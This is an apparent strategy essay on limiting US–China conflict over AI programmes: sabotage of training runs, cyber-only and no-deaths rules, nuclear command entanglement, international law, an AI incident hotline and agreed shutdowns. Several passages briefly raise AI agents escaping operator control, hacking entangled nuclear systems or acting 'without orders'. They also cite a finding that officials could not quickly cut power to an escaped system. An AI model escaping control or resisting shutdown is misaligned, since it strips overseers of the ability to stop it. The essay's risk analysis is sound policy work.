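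China had also hidden its army's arrival in Korea. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* quotes Schelling, who was puzzled by this choice. Schelling thought an early and open entry might have persuaded the United Nations command to stop with what it had already won, while the surprise attack had "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

Most of the other limits survived China's entry, even though they were now lopsided, with Chinese troops crossing the Yalu freely while American bombers did not. One limit can therefore break without ending the rest. But a limited war can still be large, and this one killed perhaps two to three million people.

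From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over North Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. Moscow kept the pilots away from the front line and the sea, where the Americans might have captured them. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but Washington said nothing publicly. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that both governments kept quiet to keep the war limited, because publicity would have created pressure to widen it.

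Carson's case gives some reason to think covert sabotage could stay limited, but the Soviet role was secret only from the public. American leaders knew they were fighting Soviet pilots, and over months they could see that the pilots kept to the same airspace. A government that finds a single spoiled training run has no such pattern from which to infer the attacker's limits.

### Cyberattacks only, and no deaths

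A rule that both sides attack AI programmes only through computer networks would do well by Schelling's standards. A virus is easy to tell from a missile, and survey respondents seem to treat the two differently even when they do the same damage. The rule becomes unclear if an agent tampers with a cooling system by hand or a supplier ships faulty parts. A ban on explosives and armed forces would be simpler to observe, although it would permit both kinds of sabotage.

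Either version favours the side that is better at cyberattacks. If American companies became very hard to hack while Chinese ones did not, Beijing might see the rule as a ban on its only effective reply. The Yalu shows that an unfair limit can last, but only if the side it hurts expects to do worse without it.

"No deaths" is easier still to understand, and the public can usually check it. A modern data centre needs few staff for its size, so an attack on one might well kill nobody. Indirect deaths are harder to count. In September 2020 ransomware disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after her ambulance was diverted to another city. Prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. If the loss of a data centre disrupted a hundred hospitals, two governments could argue for years over whether it had killed anybody.

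A few accidental deaths need not destroy this limit. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake, apologised and paid compensation. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and many Chinese people never believed the explanation, but China did not retaliate with force. The deliberate killing of an AI researcher would be much harder to treat as an exception.

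### Declared training sites

Attacks would be most confined if they hit only data centres that their owners had declared as training sites. Unlike a natural boundary such as a river, this limit does not exist until governments create it. Each would have to give its rival a list of the places where it trained its most advanced models, which would also be a list of targets. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so a government might lose less by sharing the list than it feared.

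The more serious problem is that many data centres have mixed uses. Iran claimed a military reason for hitting Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, and an attacker could probably find one for most large data centres. A state could reduce the confusion by setting aside a few sites only for AI training and letting inspectors confirm this.

Even then, the limit might last for only one round of attacks. If the victim then moved its training to an undeclared site, the attacker would have to let the work continue or break the limit. Attacking only declared sites is therefore a poor candidate for an unwritten rule, though it could work under an agreement that also specified where training was allowed to resume.

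### Chip plants, power grids and nuclear command

A limit that spared advanced chip plants would be easy to recognise, because the plants are conspicuous and there are few of them. But they take years to replace, so destroying them would delay a rival far longer than most attacks on data centres, and an attacker would be strongly tempted to break the limit. Losing Taiwan's plants would also harm the two sides unequally, because American companies rely on them for their best AI chips, while American export controls already keep most of those chips from China. Beijing might therefore see less reason to spare the plants, unless it hoped to control them itself.

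The Korean War offers a useful precedent for a limit on attacking power grids. The United States spared the big hydroelectric plants on the North Korean side of the Yalu for two years, partly because they also supplied China, then bombed them in June 1952. Most of North Korea lost power for about two weeks and north-eastern China lost part of its supply, but China did not widen the war. Breaking this limit was less dangerous because the two countries were already fighting. In peacetime, a blackout in a major city would affect millions of people who had nothing to do with the training run. The limit is least clear at a substation that serves both a data centre and the surrounding town. A ban on attacking anything outside the data centre's fence would be easier to follow.

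The most important limit is the one protecting nuclear command systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control of major cyberattacks. The US and Chinese governments both have strong reasons to want this, since a state that thinks it is losing control of its nuclear weapons may feel it has to use them.

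An attacker can obey such a rule only if it knows where the systems are. Strategists call nuclear and non-nuclear forces entangled when they depend on the same equipment. Some Chinese missiles, for example, can carry either kind of warhead, so an attack on what looks like a conventional command network could also affect nuclear forces. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), Al-Sayed warns that an AI agent that hacked into entangled systems could cause nuclear escalation. She notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, like the 2018 one, leaves room for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack.

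The owner can do more than the attacker to protect this limit, by keeping nuclear command off shared data centres and saying so publicly. But if a little command software put a data centre off limits, a government may be tempted to install some in every data centre it wanted to protect. Its rival might then stop believing any claim that a data centre was used for nuclear command, including the true ones. A public promise of separation would avoid this, and a government would give up little by making it, because no government needs to run its nuclear forces from a data centre that also provides AI services to the public.

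### Allied territory and third countries

National borders are among the most conspicuous limits. A rule against attacking the territory of allies would also keep out the countries most likely to turn a bilateral conflict into a general war. The rule would work well for missiles but would be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because they commonly pass through computers in several countries, and a data centre in one country may depend on software that runs in another.

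The rule would also leave out places that matter a great deal to AI but are not on a treaty ally's territory, such as an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi or a data centre in South-East Asia that rents computing power to Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the supply of advanced chips to such data centres overseas. Each government might regard a strike in one of these places as an attack on its own programme, even if the attacker thought it had chosen neutral ground to avoid escalation. A rule against armed attacks on any other country's territory would be clearer than one that mentioned allies.

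The United States and China could agree not to attack other countries and still disagree about whether this protected Taiwan's chip plants. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, while Washington has had no defence treaty with it since 1980 and does not say whether it would fight for it. An agreement meant to protect the plants would therefore need to name them.

Several overlapping limits would be safer than one. Suppose three limits each have an 80 per cent chance of surviving a conflict, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is then only 51 per cent, but the chance that at least one holds is 99 per cent. The second figure is too optimistic, because a government that sees its rival break one limit will expect it to break the next. Still, if leaders treated the first breach as the end of all restraint, they would give up whatever limits were left.

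### Where the law draws its lines

International law already sets some thresholds, but states disagree about one of the main ones. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force, and Article 51 allows self-defence after an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, distinguished by their "scale and effects". On this view, a state may suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

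The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of how the law applies to cyber operations, uses the court's test. Its experts agreed that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it killed people or did significant physical damage. They could not agree about one that crashed a major stock exchange without breaking anything. Spoiling a training run is similar, because it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and leave every chip intact.

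| Attack on an AI programme | Probable legal status | What lawyers would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's weights | Not a use of force | Whether spying of this kind violates sovereignty |
| Spoiling a training run | Probably illegal, but doubtful as a use of force | Whether a large financial loss is enough |
| Destroying chips through a cyberattack | Probably a use of force | Whether it is grave enough to be an armed attack |
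| Causing a blackout that kills many people | Probably an armed attack | How directly the attack caused the deaths |
| Bombing a data centre | A use of force, and very likely an armed attack | Whether one empty building is grave enough |

The legal test depends on an attack's effects, whereas a "cyber only" limit depends on the means used. If a cyberattack amounted to an armed attack, the victim could lawfully respond with a missile, provided that the response was necessary and proportionate. A government could therefore obey the law and still break the "cyber only" limit, which is the easiest one to see.

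The law on targets applies once an armed conflict has begun. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. China has joined this treaty. The United States has not, but it accepts much the same definition and reads it more broadly, to include some economic targets that sustain a war. A data centre that helps an army choose targets would qualify, but one used only to run commercial chatbots for the public would not, at least under the narrower reading. If a data centre did both, an attacker could probably treat it as a military target but would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Lawyers also disagree over whether data counts as an object at all, so a model might have less legal protection from erasure than the building has from damage.

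In peacetime a state has no lawful military targets, so the law is clearest in prohibiting the first missile strike. Once fighting had started, it would permit attacks on many of the data centres that the armed forces use, so it would do less to keep the conflict narrow.

### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up

Governments that can talk have less need to guess at each other's limits. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, an analysis from Fudan University noted, citing Reuters, that trade negotiators were mainly coordinating the two countries' discussions of AI. The negotiators already met often, which made the arrangement fairly stable, but they would not normally handle a military crisis.

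In late September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI" for super intelligence, the president's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

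The incident channel still seems to exist only on paper. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither account mentions the channel. The leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

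Bessent has described a channel that each government would use to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings could stop a country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Lawfare has described a case in which a powerful model in a third country starts behaving strangely and the two governments have only minutes to act together. But the channel doesn't seem designed for complaining of sabotage or explaining that one's own sabotage has ended. The military memorandum might suit those conversations better.

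Al-Sayed compares the proposal with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 and which still provide a secure link at all hours. Those centres pass on what a government knows about its own weapons. With AI, companies may learn of an incident first, and a government can't warn a rival until it knows about the incident itself. Al-Sayed points out that some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them.

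A working hotline is also no use if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister did not take a call from his American counterpart. According to Fortune (2023), China's leaders stay silent in such cases because they prefer to consult slowly among themselves first, and because they suspect that Americans use hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. A call announcing that an attack on a data centre was over would confirm that suspicion. The two sides would do better to agree in advance on a short standard message that an official could receive without having to negotiate.

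The need for such a message has already arisen. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026 after an analyst used an AI model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A quick question to Beijing might not have settled the matter, since a guilty government would also have denied the shipment, but it would have given the Americans a reason to check.

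### Exits and agreed shutdowns

Two governments that both want to stop may be unable to because neither is willing to look beaten. Governments have solved this problem before by agreeing on wording that each could describe differently. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan and landed on the island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans on board. It released them after 11 days in return for a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. China called the letter an apology, but the United States said it was not one.

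Attacks on AI programmes allow some similar ambiguities. A victim could tell its public that a training run had failed for technical reasons. An attacker could say that one of its AI agents had acted without orders, and the victim might pretend to believe it. But this excuse could also make sabotage more tempting, and it would stop working if anyone used it twice. The best way to end a confrontation might be a joint pause in the name of safety. Both leaders have said they want people to stay in control of AI, so each could stop a dangerous project without appearing to give in to the other.

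A pause requires each government to be able to turn off the data centres in its own country, and the American government may not be able to do so quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power. If the company would not act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. Even cutting the grid connection might not work, because in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

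Colgan and colleagues were writing about emergencies inside the United States, but the same obstacles would affect a deal with China. Suppose the two governments agreed to stop their largest training runs within 24 hours. China's government could probably make its companies comply, but an American company might ask a judge to block the order, and its run would continue while the lawyers argued. Beijing could easily mistake the delay for bad faith and restart its own run, or attack. A Chinese analyst who saw that the grid connection was off might also wrongly conclude that the chips had stopped, when they were running on another power source.

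Smaller steps would reduce the risk. Schelling recommended dividing a bargain into parts when neither side trusts the other, so that neither has much to lose at any point. A state that shuts down ten equal data centres at once loses all of that capacity if its rival cheats. If it shuts down one and waits for its rival to do the same, it risks only a tenth. But American officials might then need a company's consent, or a court's, ten times. To avoid this, Washington could require AI companies before any crisis began, by contract or by law, to shut down data centres on request. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals mostly concern who should decide to stop an AI system, and include too little about how to carry out the decision.
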